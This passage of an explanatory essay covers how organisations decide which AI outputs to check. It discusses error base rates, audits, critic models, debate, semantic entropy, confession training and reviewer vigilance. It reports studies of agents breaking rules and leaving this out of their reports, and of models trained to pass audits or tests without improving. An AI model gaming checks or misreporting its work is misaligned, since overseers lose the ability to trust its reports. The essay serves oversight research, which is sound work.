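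Even when the company has no idea which summaries are false, it may know which errors would do the most harm, and it can use that to choose what to check. If a mistake about a particular contract would lose the company 12,000 minutes instead of 1,200, a ten-minute check is worthwhile even if slightly fewer than one in a thousand such summaries is false. A quick check can be worthwhile at a similarly low rate even when a mistake would lose only 1,200 minutes. Looking up whether a cited document exists, for example, may take one minute, which is worthwhile if about one in a thousand summaries cites a document that doesn't exist.

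These are averages, and a company might reasonably pay more than the average saving to avoid a loss it could not survive.

### Adding a signal from outside

Now suppose the company has a signal that does not depend on how a summary reads, such as a program that compares the summary's dates and prices with the contract's. The program flags 80% of false summaries and 5% of true ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 16.

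If 0.5% of 10,000 summaries are false, 50 are false and 9,950 are true. The program flags 40 of the false summaries and about 498 of the true ones. So 7.4% of the flagged summaries are false, and checking one saves about 80 minutes on average. About 0.1% of the unflagged summaries are false, and checking one saves about one minute on average.

Most flags are still false alarms, about 12 for each false summary, so the reviewer should open the contract before she rejects anything.

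The table shows the total cost for 10,000 summaries, including the time spent on checks and on errors that nobody catches. It assumes that the program costs nothing to run and that the reviewer finds 90% of the errors in whatever she checks.

| | 0.5% false | 2% false |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours |
| Check everything | 1,767 hours | 2,067 hours |
| Check only flagged summaries | 370 hours | 1,228 hours |

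If 0.5% of the summaries are false, the signal makes it worth checking the flagged ones, when before it wasn't worth checking any. If 2% are false, the company no longer needs to check them all, because only about 0.4% of the unflagged ones are false.

At 0.5%, ten false summaries still have no flag. Under the rule, they are left unchecked because finding them would mean opening more than 9,000 contracts. If each error wasted 12,000 minutes, opening all of those contracts would be barely worthwhile.

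### Can published error rates supply the base rate?

To use the rule, the company needs to know how often its system is wrong. Developers and testing firms publish many figures that look like error rates, but they may measure something else. One example is the hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. The firm calculates it as:

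hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it guessed wrongly instead of admitting that it didn't know.

Models differ greatly in this respect. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives November rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

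GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% hallucination rate is its wrong answers as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, though only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that answers 40% correctly, guesses wrongly on 18% and declines the rest has a rate of only 30%, but it gives more wrong answers.

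We can calculate the share of wrong answers for models whose accuracy we also know. The firm's net score is in effect the percentage of questions a model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it got about 65% right. The table's last column counts only questions that a model answered, and ignores partial answers.

| | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
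|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

The last column is closest to what a reviewer needs, because she checks the answers a model gives. But the test questions are difficult. Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for the models, which makes the test better for comparing models but less like ordinary use. A model that is wrong about obscure facts 21% of the time may be wrong much less often when it summarises a contract it has been given.

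Error rates also change with the task and the version of the model. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found error rates from 4% to 35% on four sets of test questions. After the models were trained further to sound warmer, the probability of a wrong answer rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points. At the contract company, an increase that large would make it worthwhile to check every summary, even if people noticed only a friendlier tone.

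### Random audits

The company can measure its own error rate by checking a random sample of summaries against the contracts. Random selection also gives the reviewer a reason to check answers that look fine, so an error with no visible clue is as likely to be in her sample as an obvious one.

If 0.5% of answers are false and the reviewer catches 90% of the false ones she examines, each audit has a 0.45% chance of finding an error. The chance that 500 audits find at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0045)⁵⁰⁰, or about 90%.

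These audits take about 83 hours and find an average of 2.25 errors, which saves only 45 hours, so they are worthwhile mainly because of what the company learns. If 2% of the summaries were false, the audits would find about nine errors, and the company would know to check far more. Even one error can be useful if it has an identifiable cause, such as a type of contract the system misreads, because the reviewer can then look at similar summaries.

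If 500 audits find no errors, the system may still make some. If 0.5% of its answers were false, the audits would still find nothing about one time in ten. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at 3 divided by the number of checks, which here is 0.6%, or about 0.67% after allowing for errors the reviewer misses. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of a clean result would be less than 5%.

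That may be all the company needs to know. Without an outside signal, checking every summary is worthwhile only if more than about 0.93% of them are false, and at that rate 500 audits would all come back clean only about 1.5% of the time. A hundred clean audits would be much weaker evidence, since that would happen about 16% of the time even if 2% of summaries were false.

A clean result is not evidence against errors that the audit cannot find. If the reviewer only checks that each clause quoted in a summary exists, she will miss a summary that leaves out the clause that matters. The result also applies only to the summaries she sampled from, so the company needs a new audit when it changes the model or uses it for different contracts.

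### When the source adapts

Audits need to be unpredictable if the source can change in response to them. A person who knows that her employer checks reports on Mondays can be careful only on Mondays. Something similar can happen with an AI system even if it doesn't know the schedule. If its developers reward it for passing audits, and the audits cover only contracts above a certain value, training may make it more accurate on those contracts but not on the others. The audits would then find no errors while the overall error rate stayed high.

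To avoid this, the company can choose which summaries to audit after the system has finished them, using a method the system cannot predict. The audited summaries will then, on average, have the same error rate as the rest.

Unpredictable audits can also discourage false reports, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose a programming agent gets one point in training for each false report its developers accept. If the developers audit 5% of its reports and catch 90% of the false ones they audit, a false report has a 4.5% chance of being caught. The penalty for each one caught must then exceed about 21 points for the agent to lose more than it gains, on average, from false reports.

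Penalising errors during training can, however, make later audits less informative. Suppose 50 of 10,000 summaries are false and an audit can detect 45 of them. If training on the audit results eliminates 40 of those 45, ten false summaries remain, and audits can detect only five. The real error rate has fallen to a fifth of its original level, but the measured rate has fallen to a ninth. Wen and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, because training on simple tests taught the model to pass such tests without making its programs much more likely to work. Developers can guard against this by keeping some audits out of training and using a different kind of check in those audits.

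## Which oversight procedures can supply a reason to check?

When an answer shows no sign of a mistake, a reviewer can still find a reason to doubt it in an outside record, the model's other answers to the same question, a second model's answer, or the system's own account of what it did. Outside records are the most reliable source because they usually do not depend on the model. The other sources can help when nobody has a record or the time to consult one, but each misses a particular kind of error.

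### Comparing answers with records

The program that compared contract summaries with the contracts looked for what Levine calls a lack of correspondence. A fuller version of this check breaks an answer into claims, finds a document, log or test result relevant to each one, and shows the reviewer any mismatch along with the evidence.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a fact-checking model on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The model searched the web for evidence on each claim, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were correct for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority verdict of online raters, who could do their own research.

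Dividing the work between people and the model gave better results than using either alone. The researchers had the model check each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence by how much its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when those people could also see the search results and quotations the model had found.

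Raters relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict and confidence along with search results and quotations. Showing only the search results and quotations avoided this, probably because raters had to assess the evidence instead of copying a conclusion. As the raters improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of help that pushed them toward a conclusion made them less accurate.

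For an AI agent, the useful record is often a log of its actions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 AI models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that lacked one of its two required signatures. To determine whether an agent had broken the rule, software checked the logs and the final state of the company's records, and did not use the agent's own account.

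The agent broke the rule in 43.6% of runs when the rule was in an internal document and the agent had instructions to keep going until it finished. The final reports often did not mention this. A manager who read only the reports would often have had no reason to look further, whereas the log would have shown her the payment. But a log shows only what happened, so a company that has not decided which actions to forbid will not know what to search for. Lee and colleagues could score the runs automatically because they had written the rules themselves.

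Test results can falsely reassure a reviewer that code doesn't need checking. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, comes with tests for judging a *patch*, or proposed change to a program. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that of 14,446 AI-written patches that had passed these tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a stricter set.

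Comparison also won't reveal an error if no record exists or if the record contains the same error, as the court order in the dispute over the dog did.

### Asking the same question again

Where there is no record, a reviewer can test whether the model agrees with itself. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, automated this test, which looks for a lack of coherence between answers. It has three steps:

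1. Ask the model the same question several times. The researchers usually collected ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is *semantic entropy*. In its simplest version, the formula is

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, *H* is 0. If they split into groups of five, three and two, *H* is about 1.03. If all ten differ, it is about 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers. A high value is a reason to check.

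For example, the researchers describe asking a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Either answer would look fine to a reader who saw only one.

The researchers tested the method on 30 combinations of models and tasks. On average, a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. The figure was about 69% for a version that measured variation in wording instead of meaning.

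Some false alarms come from the grouping step. In one of the researchers' examples, the software treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers to a question about a launch date, and wrongly flagged a correct answer. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 2,976 people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. Four common automatic similarity measures had correlations of between 0.71 and 0.75 with these ratings. The measures matched the ratings less well for prompts from real chats than for questions about a short story, so software may be worse at recognising agreement in ordinary use than on standard test questions.

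More seriously, the method cannot detect an error the model repeats every time, as Farquhar and colleagues point out. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated errors that varied across 15 further answers from errors that stayed the same. When the errors varied, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong answer in 82% to 92% of comparisons with a right one, depending on the model and the questions. When the errors stayed the same, the figure was 36% to 54%, about as good as guessing or worse.

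That second result follows largely from how the researchers defined a repeated error, since answers that all mean the same thing have almost no entropy. Their finding about model size is more informative. In two families of models, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated questioning will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

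When answers differ, the reviewer still has to decide which is right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment on 122 questions about which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, an increase that could be due to chance.

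### A second model as critic

A second model can give the reviewer a reason to check the first model's answer. It receives the question, the answer and any material the first model used, and lists specific faults for the reviewer to investigate.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) summarises the best-known early work, by McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI in 2024. They trained a model to criticise code written by AI, and it caught more bugs than people working without help. For naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, so the reviewer's own check was still useful.

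Shen, Zhang and Wang tested newer critics on harder material. They selected 90 AI-written patches to Django, a tool for building websites, that had all passed the standard tests. By a stricter standard, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Three of Anthropic's models reviewed each patch at low, medium and high effort, and could write and run their own tests. The table shows how many of the wrong patches each model accepted.

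| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all the settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches they reviewed and 9% of the correct ones, a likelihood ratio of about 4.8. When they rejected a wrong patch, they usually also named the defect that the stricter test had found. If one patch in six is wrong, which is about the rate the researchers found among Django patches that had passed the standard tests, about half of the rejected patches would be wrong, so a rejection is a good reason to check. About 11% of the accepted patches would also be wrong, so an acceptance is much weaker evidence than a rejection.

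Even a weak critic can be worth using if it is cheap. The reviews averaged about nine cents each with Opus and half a cent with Haiku, far less than a programmer's time costs.

However, the standard may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original problem report may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses an AI reviewer, which gives them an interest in the subject, although the results do not favor AI reviewers.

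Other tests have found similar or larger gaps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), reviews by different models together found only 56.7% of the errors the researcher had planted in AI-generated work. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of changes to the instruction files that guide programming agents. Experts had confirmed 1,912 of the human reviewers' concerns as valid. Three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of these concerns, and together they raised 6.9%.

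About a quarter of the people's comments were about something missing, compared with 5.4% of the AI reviewers' comments. The AI reviewers commented much more on formatting. A critic that looks mainly at what is on the page will seldom give a reviewer a reason to check for what is missing, such as a clause that a contract summary leaves out.

A critic also fails if it shares the first model's mistaken belief. Suppose two critics each miss 45% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss about 20% of wrong answers. If they always make the same mistakes, the second critic adds nothing and the figure stays at 45%.

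Researchers disagree about how far models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. According to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), when models judge other models' answers, their errors are about as closely related across companies as within one. If so, a critic from another company may be no more independent than one from the same company.

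Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Of the questions on which a model from Alibaba's Qwen family made the same error every time, a larger model from Meta consistently made that error on only 9.6%. Part of the difference may come from how the researchers measured overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions, which leave two wrong models few wrong options to choose from, while Tan's questions had no fixed options. The Meta model may also have known more. A company can measure the overlap itself by giving both models questions from its own work whose answers it already knows.

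### Debate

A critic has no particular reason to find the most damaging objection. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed using debate to create an incentive. Two models defend opposing answers to a question and reply to each other for a few rounds, and then a judge picks a winner. If training rewards the model that convinces the judge, exposing the other model's errors helps each model earn that reward. The judge therefore receives a warning about each answer from a model that isn't defending it.

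In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, with three turns each and up to 100 words per turn. They were instructed to defend their sides but not trained to do so. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

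People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Among participants who instead questioned a single adviser told to defend either the true or the false answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started about ten points lower, so part of its gain may have been a return towards the average. Its final accuracy was also only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing.

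An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had a similar result. Debate raised people's accuracy about COVID-19 claims from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered the accuracy of people who had started with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a study in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often whether or not the advisers were right. Like these judges, an ordinary chatbot user hears only one side.

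Several judges can do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, giving more weight to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% after a debate. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of a small Google model fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance. A company that replaces its human judges with cheaper models therefore cannot assume that debate will still help.

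Debate seems to work best when the debaters have evidence that the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. In those experiments, debate could beat a single adviser by bringing the relevant evidence to the judge's attention. The advantage was smaller in tests on mathematics, computer code and logic.

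If both answers in a debate are wrong, neither debater has a reason to say so. A debater also cannot raise an objection that depends on a fact it does not know. Because somebody must choose the question and the two answers in advance, debate suits a disputed claim better than a long report in which nobody has doubted anything yet.

### Questions that hold evidence back

In a police interviewing method called *strategic use of evidence*, an interviewer who has footage of a suspect entering a shop first asks the suspect to describe the day freely. She then asks questions that cover the shop without mentioning the footage, and only afterward discloses it. An innocent person has little reason to leave out the visit, but a guilty one may avoid the subject or deny it. Such an account conflicts with the footage, and perhaps with the new account the suspect gives after she reveals it.

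Strategic use of evidence therefore leads people to make statements that conflict with the facts and with each other, which a direct accusation might have prevented. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that people can reach around 70% accuracy with structured methods of lie detection, but that figure covers several methods, not just this one.

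A reviewer could question a programming agent in the same way. Suppose she knows from its log that it never ran any tests. If she tells it this first, it can build its answer around that fact. If she instead starts by asking which tests it ran and what they showed, it may describe results that do not exist. She would then have a reason to check its other statements, including those for which she has no log.

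Nobody appears to have published a test of the full method on models' reports about their own work. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) discusses the police method, but it questions models to find out whether particular people or things appeared in their training data.

In the nearest study, *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers told older models to lie and then questioned them. Some gave the true answer when a user repeated the question, and many did when the user told them to stop lying. But a user who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which version was true, and the models often gave reasonable explanations for the inconsistency. Questioning alone produced only a contradiction, which is weak evidence. Interviewers can interpret the replies only by comparing them with evidence they have held back.

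The police method also assumes that the suspect knows what happened and has a plan for hiding it. A model that has invented a court case may have no correct information to hide. It will describe the case just as readily whether the reviewer asks an open question or makes an accusation, so the reviewer would do better to look the case up.

### Asking for a confession

The simplest procedure is to ask a system what it did wrong. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, call evidence and confessions the "two best ways to detect deception". An admission from someone who knows the truth can prompt suspicion and also confirm the deception.

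In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a way to train models to confess. After its main answer, a model writes a separate report on its own behaviour. Training rewards the report only for honesty, and the report does not affect the reward for the main answer, so admitting a shortcut carries no penalty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises the result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning the models seldom failed to admit misbehaviour. It also describes a project that trained models to admit factual mistakes. Those models became more likely to admit to hidden objectives too, although they had not been trained to do so.

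Without a reward for admitting failure, a model's admissions are unreliable. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* trained the same small model 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward only for solving it. The resulting models were similarly capable, solving between 34% and 49% of the problems, but one admitted 26% of its failures and another 90%.

The same study gives a reason to expect that rewarding confessions directly would make them more consistent. The researchers also trained models on examples that contained the phrase "Thanks for the question." When the examples gave no rule for where the phrase belonged, its frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across retrainings. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Models seem to reproduce a behaviour reliably if training specifies when it should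 occur, though a polite phrase is much easier to specify than an honest report.

False confessions are a problem too. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about faults that researchers had not trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four of these faults on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. Some of the confessions to inventing citations may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent citations.

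The rate of false confessions matters because most work is honest. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of its tasks and admits 80% of those. If it also confesses falsely in 20% of its other tasks, only about 17% of its confessions are true. If it confesses falsely in 2.5% of those other tasks, about 63% are true. Levine found few false confessions in his experiments on cheating, but a company cannot assume the same of its model. It can measure the rate by asking the model for confessions about tasks the company has already checked.

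A model's report that mentions no errors is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. A model can report only the errors it has some information about. If it learned a wrong dose from its training data, even an honest report will not mention the error. A model may also report falsely when it does have the information. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), inserting a true log of an agent's actions before it wrote its report reduced one kind of false report only from 80% to 71%.

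### Do machine reviewers share the human default?

Critics, AI judges and fact-checking models would be less useful if they believed whatever they read. David Markowitz and Jeffrey Hancock raised this possibility in 2024 in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*. The models they tested, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, judged between 67% and 99% of messages true, depending on the model and the prompt, while people judged 59% to 64% true. Those models are now long out of date.

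Newer tests have found no consistent tendency for AI models to believe or disbelieve people. In Markowitz and Levine (2025), *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, a Google model judged 71.7% of statements about friends to be honest, but judged more than three-quarters of the people in recorded interrogations about cheating to be lying. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models trained to reason before answering judged 59.3% of messages honest on average, a lower share than other models did.

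The largest recent test is Markowitz and Levine's 2026 study. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, made 39,200 judgments about 700 statements by people. They judged 58.3% of the statements honest and were right 54.6% of the time. The figures for people were almost the same, at 57% and 54%, in the meta-analysis that Junger and colleagues cite.

The share of statements the models judged honest varied widely around this average, depending on which of seven theories of deception the researchers gave them to apply. With truth-default theory, the models judged 88.1% of statements honest. With the verifiability approach, which treats a lack of checkable details as a sign of lying, they judged only 32.2% honest. Accuracy varied much less, from 50.9% to 58.8% across the seven theories. In signal detection terms, the instructions shifted the models' criterion but had little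 effect on their sensitivity.

The effect of instructions can also depend on the model. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) reports that asking small models to reason step by step shifted them from leaning towards honesty to leaning towards deception. Larger models leaned towards honesty whatever the prompt.

These newer experiments measure truth-bias, not whether a model becomes suspicious without being asked, and they concern lies told by people, not errors made by other models. The task given to Shen and colleagues' critics was closer to an AI reviewer's ordinary work. The critics accepted 59% of the wrong patches and 91% of the correct ones, so with equal numbers of each they would have accepted 75%. They leaned towards acceptance even though their task was to find faults. But they were better at telling good from bad than the medical editor in the earlier example, with a *d′*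 of about 1.15 compared with 0.29, although all the patches had already passed one set of tests. Unlike the models that judged statements, they could run the code.

### Do people heed a machine's flag?

A flag doesn't help if the reviewer dismisses it. Loconte and colleagues gave 373 people ten short accounts of events such as car accidents, some of them untruthful. Each account came with a verdict from a supposed AI lie detector, on a scale from certainly deceptive to certainly truthful. Participants then gave their own verdicts on the same scale. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

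When the AI classified an account as deceptive, people's own verdicts were on average 19.4 points out of 100 closer to truthful than the AI's, but when it classified an account as truthful, theirs were only 5.3 points closer to deceptive. People also differed more from the AI when it was confident that an account was deceptive. This may be partly arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and always answers near the middle of the scale will be furthest from its most confident verdicts. That cannot explain why people differed more from the AI's deceptive verdicts than from its truthful ones.

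Their resistance made them less accurate. With the better detector, people rated a randomly chosen truthful account above a randomly chosen deceptive one 76% of the time, compared with 90% for the detector's own scores. The researchers suggest that people kept presuming honesty, overestimated their own skill, and were reluctant to call someone a liar. That reluctance should matter less when the flag concerns a chatbot's claim, since rejecting the claim doesn't mean accusing a person of lying.

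AI fact-checks of news come closer to that case. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed political headlines to 2,159 Americans, some of them with fact-checks by ChatGPT. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called only 15% of the true ones true, called 20% false and was unsure about the rest.

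These fact-checks did not help people tell true headlines from false ones. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 percentage points. Belief in a false headline rose by about 9 points when ChatGPT's verdict was uncertain. So people paid attention to the fact-checks, including the wrong and uncertain ones. Human fact-checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points, mainly by increasing belief in the true ones. ChatGPT rarely confirmed a true headline, so the comparison does not show that people prefer human fact-checkers. The model was GPT-3.5, and a current one would make fewer such mistakes.

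Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave 1,372 people a false claim about gun control and an automated correction. When told the fact-checker was 67% accurate, people tended to keep believing the claim if it suited their existing views. This tendency was weaker when they were told it was 97% accurate. A company that has measured how often its flags are right could therefore make them more persuasive by telling reviewers the figure, if it is high.

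How an AI fact-checker works also affects people's trust in it. In an experiment with 291 Americans, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, found that trust depended on both the machine heuristic and its negative counterpart, the belief that machines lack human judgment. People were more likely to hold that belief when the fact-checker weighed evidence than when it looked for typical features of fake news, even though they understood the evidence-based approach better. Attaching the evidence to a flag may reduce this problem. If a flag on a contract summary includes the sentence from the contract that contradicts the summary, the reviewer can confirm the error without trusting the machine's judgment.

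## How can reviewers stay alert when errors are rare?

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even when it is in plain view. This can happen even when a reviewer has outside evidence to check against. Someone comparing contract summaries with the contracts can catch a wrong date, but after 200 summaries that match, she may stop comparing closely. The best-tested remedy is to plant known errors among the real work, so that reviewers find errors more often.

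### Why a reliable system makes reviewers worse

*Automation complacency* is a decline in how carefully people monitor a system that usually works. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not cure it.

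A reviewer who checks little is complacent only if the error rate and the possible harm justify checking more, and she may not realize she is being complacent. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, some participants deliberately skipped checks on unimportant work, while others checked less without noticing at the time. One participant described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.

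In visual searches, people miss targets more often when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images of baggage missed targets about four times as often when 1% of the images contained one as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, gives the usual explanation that when targets are rare, people want stronger evidence before they report one and give up sooner when they have not found one.

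The effect also depends on how rare each kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system that is wrong in 2% of its summaries may make twenty different kinds of mistakes, so a reviewer might see each kind only once in a thousand summaries.

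*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses when targets were rarer, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. In other experiments, some misses were slips by people who had got used to pressing the "absent" button and pressed it too quickly.

There is less evidence about AI output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of tests that could have exposed those defects. The experiment doesn't show that they missed the defects because defects were rare. In *EduPanel*, about a quarter of an AI system's ratings were wrong, and experts disagreed with 44% of the errors planted in them. If the low-prevalence effect applies to such work, the experts would have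 caught a smaller share of the errors had only one rating in fifty been wrong. A direct test would vary only how often the AI is wrong.

### Planting errors

Airport security already plants fake threats. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, which many countries require. The software adds an image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveller's bag, and a screener who spots it immediately gets a message that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take more training.

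Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor staff. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones by asking 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. In an ordinary block, 10% of the 250 displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback. Another block had 50 extra displays with feedback. For some students, these were scattered through the block and always contained a T, while for the others, they came together in the middle and half contained a T. Both arrangements helped students find more of the real Ts, and false alarms stayed rare. In a later experiment with eye tracking, planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68.0% to 75.6%.

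The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, 160 students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os, and the reverse was true when all the planted targets were Os. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters that resembled the target they had seen planted most often, but did not look at more letters overall, which may explain the result.

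For contract summaries, this suggests planting wrong dates would help a reviewer find wrong dates but not missing clauses. A company would need to plant every kind of error it cares about. The best errors to plant are those it has already found in the system's real output, because a reviewer can learn to recognise artificial errors without getting better at catching real ones. But these still leave out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet.

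Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, tested a similar idea on a working platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants looked for cancerous white blood cells. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. Of the images without feedback, 20% showed cancerous cells. The researchers varied that percentage among the images with feedback.

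When that share was also 20%, participants missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback, and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When the share was 50%, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports the same trade-off in earlier work by Wolfe's group. The group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, but they also increased false alarms. Becker's students may have avoided this increase because a T is hard to mistake for anything else. Reviewers of AI summaries can open the contract before rejecting anything, so a few more false alarms would mostly take up time.

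### How many to plant, and at what cost

Planted targets were common in these experiments. Becker's scattered targets appeared in one in six displays. On Epping's platform, a third of the images had known answers and up to half of those were cancerous, so known cancers made up as many as one in six images. Planting fewer targets may help less. When only 10 of 200 displays contained a planted target of a particular kind, the benefit for that kind was small and barely distinguishable from chance.

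Suppose a company's reviewers compare 100 summaries with their contracts each day, at 10 minutes each, and two of the summaries are false. The company adds 20 false summaries so that one item in six is a planted error, and these take 200 minutes to review. If detection rises by 7.6 percentage points, as it did in Becker's eye-tracking experiment, the reviewers catch about 0.15 more real errors a day. If each missed error wastes 20 hours of work, that saves about 182 minutes, slightly less than the 200 minutes spent on the planted errors. Planting errors would be worthwhile if missed errors did more harm, or if a smaller share of planted errors worked nearly as well.

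Planted errors also measure how well reviewers are doing. If reviewers catch 15 of 20, the company can estimate that they catch about 75% of similar real errors, and it needs that estimate to interpret its audits. Results over time can show when a reviewer's performance drops and she needs a break, as Becker and colleagues suggest for screeners.

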